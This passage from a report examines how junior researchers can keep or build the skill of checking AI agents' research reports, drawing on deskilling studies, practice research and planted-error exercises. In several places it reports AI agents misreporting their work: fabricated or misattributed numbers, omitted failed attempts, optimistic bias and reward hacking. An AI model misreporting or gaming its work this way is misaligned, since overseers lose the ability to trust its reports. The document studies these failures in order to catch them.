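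Reviewing the agent's edits carefully did not fully make up for not writing the code. The seven students who accepted edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for the six who accepted them automatically. The careful reviewers also knew more about web programming beforehand, but they still scored below the chatbot group's average.

This finding may not apply to checking, because the gap in comprehension appeared in three of the four kinds of question, but not when students had to predict what the game would do if a piece of code changed. Of the four, that kind of question is perhaps the closest to debugging. The other three tested whether students knew what was in the code and what it was for, and a researcher can look up much of that while reading a report.

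### Years of practice with AI available

An hour-long experiment cannot show what happens when people learn with AI for years. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) tried to find out by following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Yao distinguishes people who let AI replace their practice from those who use it to practise better. Both can submit the same polished program, so the difference shows only when they have to work without AI.

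Codeforces does not record who uses AI, so Yao looked for likely signs of it. Someone who submits AI-written programs should solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick corrections after a failure. Yao combined these three signs into one score.

Ordinary users with higher scores tended to improve more slowly. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of about 300. The pattern was stronger among people who started later. Each additional unit of the score was associated with a gain about 4 points smaller for people who entered their first rated contest between 2015 and 2018, 11 points smaller for those who started between 2019 and mid-2021, and 23 points smaller for those who started after GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, appeared.

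The results were different for finalists in two elite contests that prohibit AI, whose scores did not clearly predict how much their ratings improved. In one of these contests, Yao also looked at people who had started competing after Copilot appeared. Those whose habits had shifted further in the AI-like direction were on teams that solved slightly more problems, about 0.16 more per standard deviation of that shift, compared with an average of 4.8 problems solved. This result comes from only 67 people.

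Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds, which also prohibit AI, had already eliminated people who let AI replace their practice, so the finalists were using it to learn. But finalists also have coaches and strong teammates, which might explain the difference without any filtering.

The score is also doubtful. Habits did not change sharply when ChatGPT came out, and they differed most on hard problems, where AI was least likely to give a correct first answer. The difference between finalists and other users also depends partly on which users stayed active. The study therefore raises the possibility of two kinds of AI use, but it is less useful for measuring how much either one affects skill.

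Several experiments that Yao reviews make that possibility more credible:

- High-school students with ordinary ChatGPT did 48% better in mathematics practice, then 17% worse in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided the loss.
- Call-centre workers who had been using an AI assistant still handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it.
- In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, only the senior ones later did better without AI than colleagues who had never had it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly.

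The call-centre result is direct evidence that people can learn from working alongside AI. The experiments with students and developers suggest that people learn when they have to work something out, and that AI makes this easy to skip. This conclusion is weaker than the argument's second premise, that people must write the code and make the errors themselves.

### Who runs the quick tests now

In February 2026, the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos described one way students are losing work to agents (quoted in Willison, 2026). To explore a new idea, he used to put together something rough himself or "ask a student to run something short for signal". If the result looked promising, they would go deeper. Now he gives the question to Claude Code and gets a first answer after a few days of computing, without taking up anyone else's time.

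These quick tests were probably good training because the question was small, the answer came soon, and a supervisor was waiting to discuss it. The 50-line notebook test of many-shot jailbreaking was one example. A student who no longer gets such requests misses both the coding practice and the conversation about the result.

This is one researcher's account of his own habits, and he said he didn't know how the change would affect research in the long term. Still, it is more specific evidence for the third premise than figures on how much code agents write, because it concerns a task supervisors used to give beginners.

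Researchers can still run experiments by hand, but they give up the time an agent would save. In Shen and Tamkin's study, using AI saved only about two minutes on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a real experiment, a current agent might save several days, and a fellow with four months to produce a paper will find that hard to refuse.

A student can also use an agent to test their own ideas. Someone who once ran one experiment a week might now see the results of ten. If they predict each result before looking at it, they could get more practice at interpreting results than a fellow did in 2023. They would get much less practice at finding out why a program produced the wrong number, so the third premise is true mainly of debugging.

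### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Senior researchers may lose skills they no longer use, and juniors may never acquire them. Bainbridge wrote that a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring an automated plant "may now be an inexperienced one". She also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

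A simple model shows how the first group can hide the problem in the second. Suppose skill grows in proportion to hands-on practice and fades at a constant rate. Then skill after t years is

S(t) = gh/δ + (S₀ − gh/δ) × e^(−δt)

where S₀ is the starting level, h is the amount of practice, g is how much skill each unit of practice adds, and δ is the rate of fading. Set the level that full-time practice would eventually sustain at 100, and let δ be 0.2 a year. If agents take over four-fifths of the practice, the results after two years look like this:

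| Researcher | Skill at the start | Skill after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Senior, one-fifth of the old practice | 100 | 74 |
| Junior, full practice | 0 | 33 |
| Junior, one-fifth of the old practice | 0 | 7 |

A lab of senior researchers might notice little for several years, even if every new recruit was falling far behind. The model's numbers are invented, and it assumes that only hands-on practice builds skill, so it illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it.

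The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

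The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of them in the three months before the introduction of AI and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, so this would be a loss of skill rather than a failure to acquire it.

Others doubted that the doctors had lost any skill. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of examinations, with and without AI, had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more growths. He also questioned whether people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have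 changed their habits.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested another interpretation, which they called skill reallocation. Doctors with a reliable tool may practise spotting growths less and pay more attention to other parts of the examination. That is harmful only if they still need the old skill when the tool is off or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis for proper trials to test.

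A later trial did not find a lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
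|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing access to the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work.

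The trial could have missed a moderate effect. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. That group's result is compatible with a detection rate from about 27% to 39%, allowing for differences between the doctors but not between their patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning from October 2026, identified the Polish study as the only direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to AI.

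Neither study followed beginners. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 examinations. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warned that trainees who use AI might never learn to search systematically, because they would look for the AI's markings instead of for growths. Junior researchers are closer to these trainees than to the doctors in either study, but nobody has yet tested the warning.

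### Would new researchers check badly?

None of these studies asked people to find faults in an agent's research report, so the argument's conclusion remains a prediction. The evidence for it is strongest for diagnosing faulty code. In Shen and Tamkin's study, people who relied most on AI learned little about a new library, and their group's largest deficit was in debugging. The evidence is much weaker for judging whether a metric fits the research question or whether a write-up overstates its results, because no experiment tested those skills.

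If checking resembles the coding sessions that Anthropic analysed, where intermediate users did almost as well as experts, a junior researcher might need a few months of hands-on work rather than a few years. But success in those sessions depended only partly on catching the agent's mistakes.

Hands-on experience also leaves people unprepared for some of the ways agents fail. Someone who debugs their own experiments doesn't learn to check whether a report leaves out 29 of 30 attempts, because they already know how many they made.

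Bainbridge's paper also points out that even skilled people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, as experiments on attention have shown. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If an agent's reports are right 99 times out of 100, an experienced checker may approve the wrong one out of habit. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

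### Which hands-on work mattered

Much of what junior researchers did by hand probably taught them nothing about checking. In Shen and Tamkin's study, some AI users typed out the assistant's code and others pasted it in. Those who typed took longer but scored about the same on the quiz. Most of the errors people ran into were slips, such as misspelt names, that they corrected quickly and that were unrelated to the library they were learning.

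One way to separate useful work from toil is to ask whether a fault could have gone unnoticed. A program that crashes produces no result, so the crash can't mislead anyone. A script that counts every apology as caving runs perfectly and produces a believable number. Finding the cause of a fault like that is practice for checking an agent's report, because the same fault could appear there. For the sycophancy experiment, a rough division might look like this:

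| Work | What it could teach a checker | Worth doing by hand? |
|---|---|---|
| Typing code, correcting typos, installing the right version of Python | Almost nothing about results | No |
| Queueing and restarting training jobs | Roughly how long training takes | No |
| Tracing a wrong score to its cause | How a bug can produce a believable number | Yes, several times |
| Tuning the model used for comparison | How a badly tuned comparison makes a new method look good | Yes, once or twice |
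| Repeating the training with new seeds | How far chance can move a score | No, but guess the spread before looking |
| Reading the model's answers | What caving looks like, and what a script might mistake for it | Yes, in every project |

The table is a judgment, since nobody has compared how these tasks affect people's ability to check agents' work. But it suggests that only a fairly small part of the manual work helps people learn to check. A junior could hand most of the programming to an agent and still track down wrong scores personally, and practice without AI could cover some of the other useful work.

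But people often can't tell in advance which kind of work they are facing. A researcher fixing a crash may open the data file and see that all the questions about geography come first, so the supposedly random test set was not random. An agent might fix the same crash in a minute and leave the order of the questions unchanged.

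## How fast the skill can be learned and how soon it goes out of date

A junior researcher who hands most of the programming to agents loses some practice but sees far more results. An agent can finish a version of the sycophancy experiment overnight, so a fellow can write down a prediction in the evening and compare it with the result in the morning. If people acquire judgment by seeing many cases and how each turned out, they should acquire it faster with agents.

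People do seem to learn one part of the job, writing specific instructions, quickly. In TasteVal, the monitor rejected far fewer of the experts' instructions at the end of a run than at the start, and Jaffe and Sherburn report that the median run took a person only 67 hours of work. Quick feedback may have helped, since the experts found out at once when an instruction was too vague. Their later experiments may also have been easier to describe, if many were small changes to earlier ones.

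### The conditions for reliable intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed that people need two things to develop good judgment through practice. They need a regular environment, in which the cues they can observe reliably go with particular outcomes, and long practice with prompt, unambiguous feedback. The two psychologists agreed on this even though Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting faulty intuitions, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other experts whose intuitions work. Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both a regular environment and good feedback, and some can detect a dangerous infection before the blood test does. People who pick stocks lack a regular environment, so experience helps them little. A regular environment can still involve chance, which is why people can become skilled at poker.

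Spotting faulty results probably meets these conditions well. A scoring script that reads an empty file, or a test set that overlaps with the training data, tends to leave the same traces each time. A researcher who suspects a fault can often confirm it within hours. But they get no feedback on a fault they never suspected, because nothing happens when they approve a wrong report.

Selective checking makes this worse. Suppose a junior investigates only disappointing results and finds a bug in a third of them. They may conclude that bugs mostly make results worse and that good results are sound, even though they never checked the good ones. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment "wicked" if experience in it teaches people the wrong intuition. His best-known example is a doctor who predicted which patients would develop typhoid but was infecting them himself by examining their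 tongues with unwashed hands.

Designing experiments is a noisier task, but it seems regular enough to learn. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 TasteVal experiments, and measured each error against how much scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61. By rerunning some experiments with new seeds, they estimated that even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.21. Up to two-thirds of the 0.61 is therefore predictable in principle, and models have already closed half the gap between 0.61 and 0.21. Nobody has measured how quickly people improve at this.

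Running an experiment also gives incomplete feedback on its design. A missing control doesn't stop the experiment from running, and the researcher doesn't see what a different design would have shown. A junior who only compares predicted and actual scores could get very good at forecasting the caving rate without noticing that it is the wrong thing to measure.

Choosing problems fits the conditions least well. Agents might cut a project from four months to one, so that in two years a junior chooses 24 problems instead of six. But other researchers would still need months or years to find out whether the results mattered, and experienced researchers often disagree about which proposals are better. Kahneman and Klein cite a long study in which political experts forecast distant events no better than ordinary newspaper readers. With agents, a pilot can show within a day whether a problem is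 tractable, though not whether it is important.

A junior may therefore improve quickly at one of these judgments and hardly at all at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. Auditors, for example, can be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. People find it hard to tell where their expertise ends, and confidence is a poor guide. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, even though statistics showed his predictions were almost worthless. A junior who has caught many bugs could feel just as sure about which problems matter.

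### Twenty results a week, five of them checked

Suppose a researcher working by hand finishes one experiment a week, or 26 in six months. With agents that return 20 results a week, they would get 520 in the same time. If each result takes two hours to check and the researcher has ten hours a week for checking, they can verify five a week, or 130 in six months. They would see 20 times as many results as before but get dependable feedback on only five times as many.

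Two hours is enough for only the quickest checks, up to reading 50 dialogues. Adding the tests for leaked data, faulty code and noise would bring the total to about 12 hours. At that rate the researcher could verify only 22 results in six months, fewer than they would have produced by hand. This comparison makes agents look somewhat worse than it should, since few people check their own experiments so thoroughly. One test of a scoring script also covers every experiment that uses it, so related experiments take less time to check.

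The sum also leaves out the smaller surprises that the researcher would have had to explain in each hand-run experiment, such as a strange training curve.

It might seem that the 390 unverified results can do no harm, but people can learn false lessons from them. Take the simplest case, in which each report says only whether a method worked, about half of all methods do work, and a share e of the reports is wrong in either direction. For estimating how often methods of this kind work, an unchecked report is worth

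(1 − 2e)²

of a checked one. If 30% of reports are wrong, this comes to 16%, so all 520 reports without any checking would be worth about 83 verified results. The researcher would learn more from the 130 they had time to check.

Errors that point the same way are more harmful, because extra results don't average them out. Goodfire found that agents lean towards optimism. Suppose 15% of the 520 experiments truly succeed, and another 30% fail but look like successes because of bugs or selective reporting. The researcher sees 234 successes, 156 of them false, and will come to believe that such methods work 45% of the time. Each new batch of results will make them more confident in that figure.

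How often agents' reports are wrong depends heavily on the task and the standard. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions that scientists had proposed. Of the 135 papers the agents wrote, 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. The check was strict, since a single fault failed a paper. The judge was an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's two agents passed most often.

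*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) also used a model from another company to judge 30 of the same papers. That model ranked the agents' makers in the same order but passed twice as many papers. The exact failure rate is therefore unreliable, but both judges found many faulty papers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also examined 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. In the sycophancy experiment, a report might give a caving rate of 29% for the held-out questions when that figure came from the questions the agent had used for tuning. Searching the files for the number would seem to confirm the claim. In the study, this kind of search accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers. A junior who checks this way learns something false about the method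 and learns to trust the agent too much.

Software can save some checking time. A program that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built certified about a quarter of the numbers it examined, and people agreed with it in 78 of 85 cases, though even a certified number can come from a badly designed experiment. Most of the numbers it could not certify were also correct, so someone still has to look at those.

An AI reviewer gives feedback faster, but the feedback may be misleading. Ding and colleagues cite audits in which automated reviewers overrated papers written by language models and marked down statements that were critical or pointed out risks. A junior researcher who revised their write-ups to please such a reviewer might learn to leave out caveats.

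### A trial with programming students

Learning might also speed up if each hour of practice were more useful. Some tutoring systems withhold full solutions so that learners have to work them out. A team at Tsinghua University tested this in one of the trials reported in *AI Cosmos* (AI Cosmos Team, 2026). The 54 learners, mostly first-year undergraduates, used one of three forms of the same language model to practise competitive programming. In each of two sessions, they studied a problem with the AI, tried a second with help if needed, and solved a third alone. A week later they took a test with two new problems, and two experts graded the code without knowing which form each learner had used.

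| AI during practice | Learners | Average test score (out of 100) | Problems mastered (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without restrictions | 17 | 61.5 | 0.76 |
| Tutor that withheld full solutions | 18 | 49.8 | 0.50 |
| Withheld full solutions, and gave learners a workbench for running and debugging code | 19 | 68.0 | 1.11 |

The tutor group scored lowest, so the trial provides no evidence that withholding solutions helps by itself. But differences this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Because the groups were small and their scores varied widely, the trial could reliably detect only differences of around 28 points or more between two groups.

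Both groups had an AI that withheld solutions, but the workbench group mastered significantly more problems than the tutor group. This fits the idea that people learn by running and repairing code, but the team tested several outcomes and was evaluating its own product. Most of the 140 students it recruited also did not finish. Some of those students already knew the material, but others may have dropped out because they disliked the AI they were given.

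The trial was very different from research training. Competitive programming problems have known answers and an automatic judge, so they meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions almost perfectly. The students wrote their own code and didn't have to find faults in someone else's report. Their scores didn't vary with a random seed, and they didn't have to decide which problem was worth solving. At most, the result suggests letting a junior run and change an agent's code instead of only discussing it. The trial also measured what students could do after two sessions, so it is only indirect evidence about how fast people learn.

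### What changes with the next model

Even a junior who learns quickly may find that the lessons go out of date. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, tested this on his own collection of notes and scripts, which AI agents edited daily. Over about six weeks he logged 118 failures and often added a rule or an automatic check to prevent a repeat. He then replayed five of the tasks on a newer model, with and without the fix. The agent finished four, and on three of those it avoided the old mistake even without the fix.

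The failure that did recur was forgetting to update a count in the documentation after adding a file. Out-of-date documentation was also the most common problem in the log. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi argues that it recurs because the files keep changing, whichever model edits them.

The study covers one person's files, with three runs per condition. A mistake that an agent makes 60% of the time has about a 6% chance of not appearing in any of three runs. A replay of one old mistake on two older models reproduced it only once, so some of these failures may have always been rare rather than fixed by a better model.

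Other studies also suggest that agents' common faults change over time. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) found that, on long security tasks, Gemini 2.5 mostly failed before it had observed the state of the system, while Gemini 3.7 usually got past that point but often failed later. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), choosing the wrong tool now accounts for only 2.5% of persistent failures, while using the right tool on the wrong record or with the wrong filter accounts for 17.6%. The second kind of mistake is probably harder to spot when skimming a log, because the command runs normally.

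On the other side, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 800 research runs by eight combinations of model and software. It sorted the failures into 45 patterns and found the same patterns in all eight combinations. Across the patterns, agents did not compare their conclusions with their findings and revise those conclusions. This is good evidence that a lesson learned on one company's agent applies to another's, but weaker evidence that the lesson will last, because the models came from roughly the same period.

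Models are also getting better at these judgments, though unevenly. On TasteVal and in Anthropic's test, they are improving quickly at designing experiments and proposing next steps, respectively. But on TASTE, even the best model is only somewhat better than chance at predicting which proposals researchers prefer. If these trends continue, agents will catch up with juniors at designing experiments sooner than at choosing problems, which is also the slowest skill to learn.

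Reward hacking may be declining too. In TasteVal, it occurred in none of the final submissions from the four best models, compared with 8% of those from the older model o3. But Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks and prompts to discourage it, and with 42 to 48 runs per model they could easily have missed a rate of a few per cent.

### Where to invest months

Some problems come from experiments themselves and would remain even if agents were perfectly honest. Others come from how developers currently train agents, or from one particular model. The table's last column is a judgment.

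| What a junior could learn | Source of the problem | How long it is likely to stay useful |
|---|---|---|
| How far chance can move a score, and how much the best of many attempts overstates | Random variation and selection | Indefinitely |
| Which control a claim needs | The logic of comparison | Indefinitely |
| How test data leak into training data | Copied and reused data | Indefinitely, though new routes will appear |
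| That reports tend to omit failed attempts | Training that rewards good-looking work | Perhaps several generations of models |
| Which mistakes a given agent makes most | One model and its software | Until the next release, or a little longer |
| Which wording keeps an agent working overnight | One model and its software | A few months |

The case for spending months learning about noise, controls and leakage is that researchers need this knowledge whether a person or an agent runs the experiment. Knowing the theory is also not enough. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which skilled statisticians, including two who had written textbooks, chose poor sample sizes when they relied on intuition.

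That study also supports the case against spending months. It recommended calculating the sample size rather than developing a better feel for it, and a junior can learn the calculation in an afternoon. Agents can do such calculations too, and some already notice noise without being prompted. A reasonable compromise might be a few weeks of study followed by months of applying the methods to real results, since the difficult part is noticing when a result needs them.

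For knowledge of a particular model, the answer depends on how much carries over to its successor. Suppose the knowledge saves s hours a week, each model stays in use for L weeks, and a share r of the benefit survives each change of model. The total saving is

sL / (1 − r)

If the knowledge saves two hours a week and a new model arrives every 16 weeks, it saves 32 hours with the first model, enough to make up for 32 hours of study. If a quarter of the benefit carries over to each new model, the total saving is 43 hours, or about a week of work. If nine-tenths carries over, it is 320 hours, or eight weeks. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays suggest that the fraction carried over is low, and the patterns that Fei and colleagues found might suggest that it is higher, but neither study measured it.

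Current agents differ a great deal, which is a reason to invest more time in studying the one you use. In the integrity check by Lee and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, and the other six agents never passed. A fellow with four months to finish a project has good reason to find out quickly how their agent fails, even if the knowledge is useless a year later. Someone who has studied several models this way may also get faster at studying the next one, though no experiment has tested this.

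Outdated rules for checking agents' work can do damage. A junior researcher who learned to look for invented data with one model may keep looking for it when a newer agent's main error is misattributing real numbers. Research taste carries a similar risk, because hunches about which methods work can become outdated in such a fast-changing field.

A junior researcher can limit the effort and risk of adapting to a new model by saving the tasks on which an agent failed and rerunning them when the model arrives. Each task needs more than three runs, because a model that makes no mistakes in three runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. After 20 runs without a mistake, that upper bound falls to 14%.

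## Exercises for practising verification

Junior researchers who check agents' reports every day get plenty of practice, but nobody tells them which errors they missed. They can get that feedback from exercises that use reports whose errors are already known. Psychologists who study expertise have argued for decades about what makes practice with feedback work.

### What deliberate practice requires

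In 1993, the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and his colleagues compared violinists at a music academy and used the term "deliberate practice" for the kind of practice that the best violinists did more of. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) restates the original definition. A qualified teacher finds a specific weakness that a student could improve before the next lesson, and sets an activity that gives immediate feedback. The student then repeats the activity, changing something each time, until the weakness is gone. Ericsson and Harwell call merely doing an activity "naïve practice". A fellow who approves reports all day is practising in this way.

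Researchers disagree about how much deliberate practice matters. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) reports a meta-analysis of 88 studies in which practice explained 14% of the variation in performance between people. Practice explained 24% of the variation in games, 23% in music and 20% in sports, but only 5% in education and 1% in professions. The violinists may have been an unusually favourable case. According to *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, practice correlated with performance at 0.70 in that study, compared with an average of 0.48 across studies of music.

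Ericsson and Harwell excluded studies whose practice or performance measures did not meet their criteria. In the remaining studies, practice explained 29% of the variation in performance, or 61% after correction for measurement error. Hambrick and colleagues object that Ericsson's definition kept changing, and that he had rejected studies he once cited to support his theory.

Both sides are explaining why people differ in skill, not how much practice helps any one person. Everyone in a group could improve enormously even if hours of practice predicted little about who ended up best. In one chess study that Hambrick and colleagues cite, players took from about 3,000 to 23,600 hours to reach master level. Checking research is more like a profession than like playing the violin, so the 1% figure for professions is still a reason for caution.

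The three conditions (a specific weakness, immediate feedback, repetition) are at least a sensible guide to designing exercises. The five exercises below are proposals, and their times are guesses.

| Exercise | Weakness it trains | Time | When feedback comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with planted errors | Approving a report because it reads well | 20 minutes per report | At once |
| The log of a gamed run | Trusting a rising score | Half a day | The same day |
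| Predicting results | Finding every result unsurprising | 2 minutes per prediction | When the experiment ends |
| Rebuilding a result without AI | Not knowing how code produces a believable wrong number | 1–2 days | At the end |
| Judging proposals alone, then in pairs | Adopting a confident person's opinion | 2 hours | At once, where experts agree |

### Reports with planted errors

The mentor needs about 20 short reports by agents, with their code and logs, that somebody has already checked thoroughly. Half stay as they are. The mentor puts one mistake into each of the others, for example:

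- the scoring script counts every apology as caving;
- the report quotes the caving rate on the questions used for tuning, not the held-out ones;
- the control had half as much training as the method;
- one of the five seeds crashed, and the average silently leaves it out.

These are all honest mistakes that a hurried colleague could make. The exercise doesn't need sabotage or elaborate deception, because it is meant to teach people to catch ordinary mistakes.

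The trainee spends 20 minutes on each report, decides whether it is flawed or sound, and says where any fault is. The mentor then reveals the answer. If the trainee missed an error, they work out which check would have exposed it. The next session includes two or three more errors of that kind in different experiments, so that the trainee practises finding them and is not only tested.

A flag should count as correct only if the trainee locates the planted error. But if a trainee finds a real error that everyone else missed, the mentor should give credit and correct the answer key. This may happen often, since most of the agents' papers that Lee and colleagues examined failed an integrity check. It is easier to be sure that the "sound" examples contain no errors if each one is a single claim with its supporting files instead of a whole report.

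*Educating the Agentic Engineer* (Alenezi, 2026) proposes similar exercises for engineering degrees. Students would look for defects a teacher has planted in AI-generated work, and keep records comparing how much they trusted an agent with how accurate it was. They would work with more autonomous agents only after showing that they could check less autonomous ones. Alenezi argues that students who have never caught an agent being confidently wrong "have learned deference". The proposal synthesises research from several fields, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

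### Scoring twenty reports

Counting only the errors a trainee catches would reward someone who flags everything. A better measure is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which psychologists use for how well a person tells two kinds of thing apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of flawed reports that the trainee flags, F is the share of sound reports they flag, and z, like Φ⁻¹ earlier, converts a proportion into standard deviations. A trainee who guesses scores zero, however often they flag reports.

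Suppose two trainees, Priya and Tom, each read 20 reports, 10 of them flawed. Priya flags 8 of the flawed reports and 3 of the sound ones, so her d′ is z(0.8) − z(0.3), or 0.84 + 0.52, which is about 1.4. Tom flags 9 flawed and 7 sound reports. He catches more errors, but his d′ is only 1.28 − 0.52, or about 0.8.

Real reports may be flawed much less often than half the time. If a share b of them is flawed, the share of a trainee's flags that are right is

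bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

For 1,000 real reports of which 5% are flawed, the results would be:

| | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reports flagged (of 50) | 40 | 45 |
| Sound reports flagged (of 950) | 285 | 665 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 6% |
| Share of approved reports that are flawed | 1.5% | 1.7% |

Only about one in eight of Priya's flags would be right. Tom catches five more errors than she does, but the error rate among the reports he approves is no lower, because he approves so few.

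Whether it is acceptable for only one in eight flags to be right depends on what a flag leads to. If each flag leads to another hour of checking, Priya's method takes about eight hours of checking to find one error, which could be well worth it for a result that other experiments will build on. If flagged results are thrown away, she would discard seven sound results for every flawed one. She could instead flag a report only when she is more confident. With the same d′, if she flagged 5% of sound reports, she would catch about 39% of the flawed ones, and 29% of her flags would be right.

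Twenty reports are also too few to show that Priya is better than Tom. The difference between their scores is 0.6, and its standard error is about 0.9. With 100 flawed and 100 sound reports each, the standard error would fall to about 0.3, and a difference of 0.6 would be barely large enough to distinguish from chance. A single session is therefore useful for showing trainees what they missed, but not for ranking them.

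### Peer reviewers and inserted errors

The closest evidence on planted errors comes from peer review at medical journals. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers about clinical trials. The 609 participants, all *BMJ* reviewers, reviewed the first paper before any training. One group then attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-study package, and a control group got neither.

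Two to three months later, on the second paper, the home-study group found an average of 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the control group. Training helped, but trained reviewers still missed about two-thirds of the errors. Four-fifths of those who gave an opinion after the workshop had expected their reviews to improve.

It is less clear whether the gain lasted. A small lasting benefit is possible, but nobody has shown a large one. On the third paper, about six months after the second, the trained groups found 3.37 and 3.18 errors and the control group found 2.71. Schroter and colleagues concluded that the benefit was no longer apparent, because the difference was not significant after they adjusted for baseline scores and multiple tests. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, which summarises a 2023 review of ten trials, is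 slightly more favourable. It reports that reviewers found 3.25 errors with training and 2.7 without, based on a single trial of 418 reviewers. Cochrane has little confidence in these numbers, which closely match the results for Schroter's third paper.

The training did have one lasting effect, on how often reviewers recommended rejection. The home-study group recommended rejecting the second paper 92% of the time and the third 91%, compared with 76% and 74% in the control group. Rejection was the right answer, because every test paper was full of errors. But the trial included no sound papers, so Schroter and colleagues could not tell whether training had made reviewers more discerning or just harsher. They measured H but not F, so reviewers who had become more like Tom would have been counted as improved.

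*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, shows that some errors were much easier to find than others. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, and were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context. Some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper, which is a reason to plant only one error in each practice report.

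The training happened only once, so it was far from deliberate practice, which would have kept returning to each reviewer's own mistakes until they stopped making them. The weak results don't rule out that a longer programme would work, but they are a good reason to expect little from a one-day workshop on checking agents.

Checklists have a mixed record. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, early-career reviewers who had trained with an online checklist tool were better than journals' usual process at noticing when trial reports left out necessary details. But Cochrane found that emailing reviewers a reminder to use a checklist probably makes little or no difference. It is also easier to notice that a report omits a checklist item than to find an error in what it includes.

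### False threats in real baggage

Airports plant errors continuously through a technique called threat image projection, in which X-ray machines sometimes add the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button to report a threat, the system immediately shows that it was false, and the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

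One reason for doing this is that people tend to miss things they rarely see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when 1% of the images contained one as when 50% did. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, rarity also makes people more reluctant to report a target, so they raise fewer false alarms too. Priya's practice scores may therefore overstate how much she will catch at work. After weeks of sound reports, she would probably flag fewer reports, both flawed and sound.

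In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search screens of Ls for a T, which most screens didn't contain. The students found more of the Ts on these ordinary screens when the researchers mixed in extra screens that always contained a T and told them afterwards where it was.

The benefit was narrow. In a second experiment, the students looked for either a T or an O. When all the inserted targets were the same letter, the students got better at finding only that letter. In a fourth experiment, 80% of the inserted targets were one letter and 20% were the other. Detection of the more common letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other did not change significantly. Trainees who practise only on planted coding bugs might therefore get no better at spotting a missing control. Letters are much simpler than reports,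 though, and Becker and colleagues think that varied examples might help people recognise a whole category.

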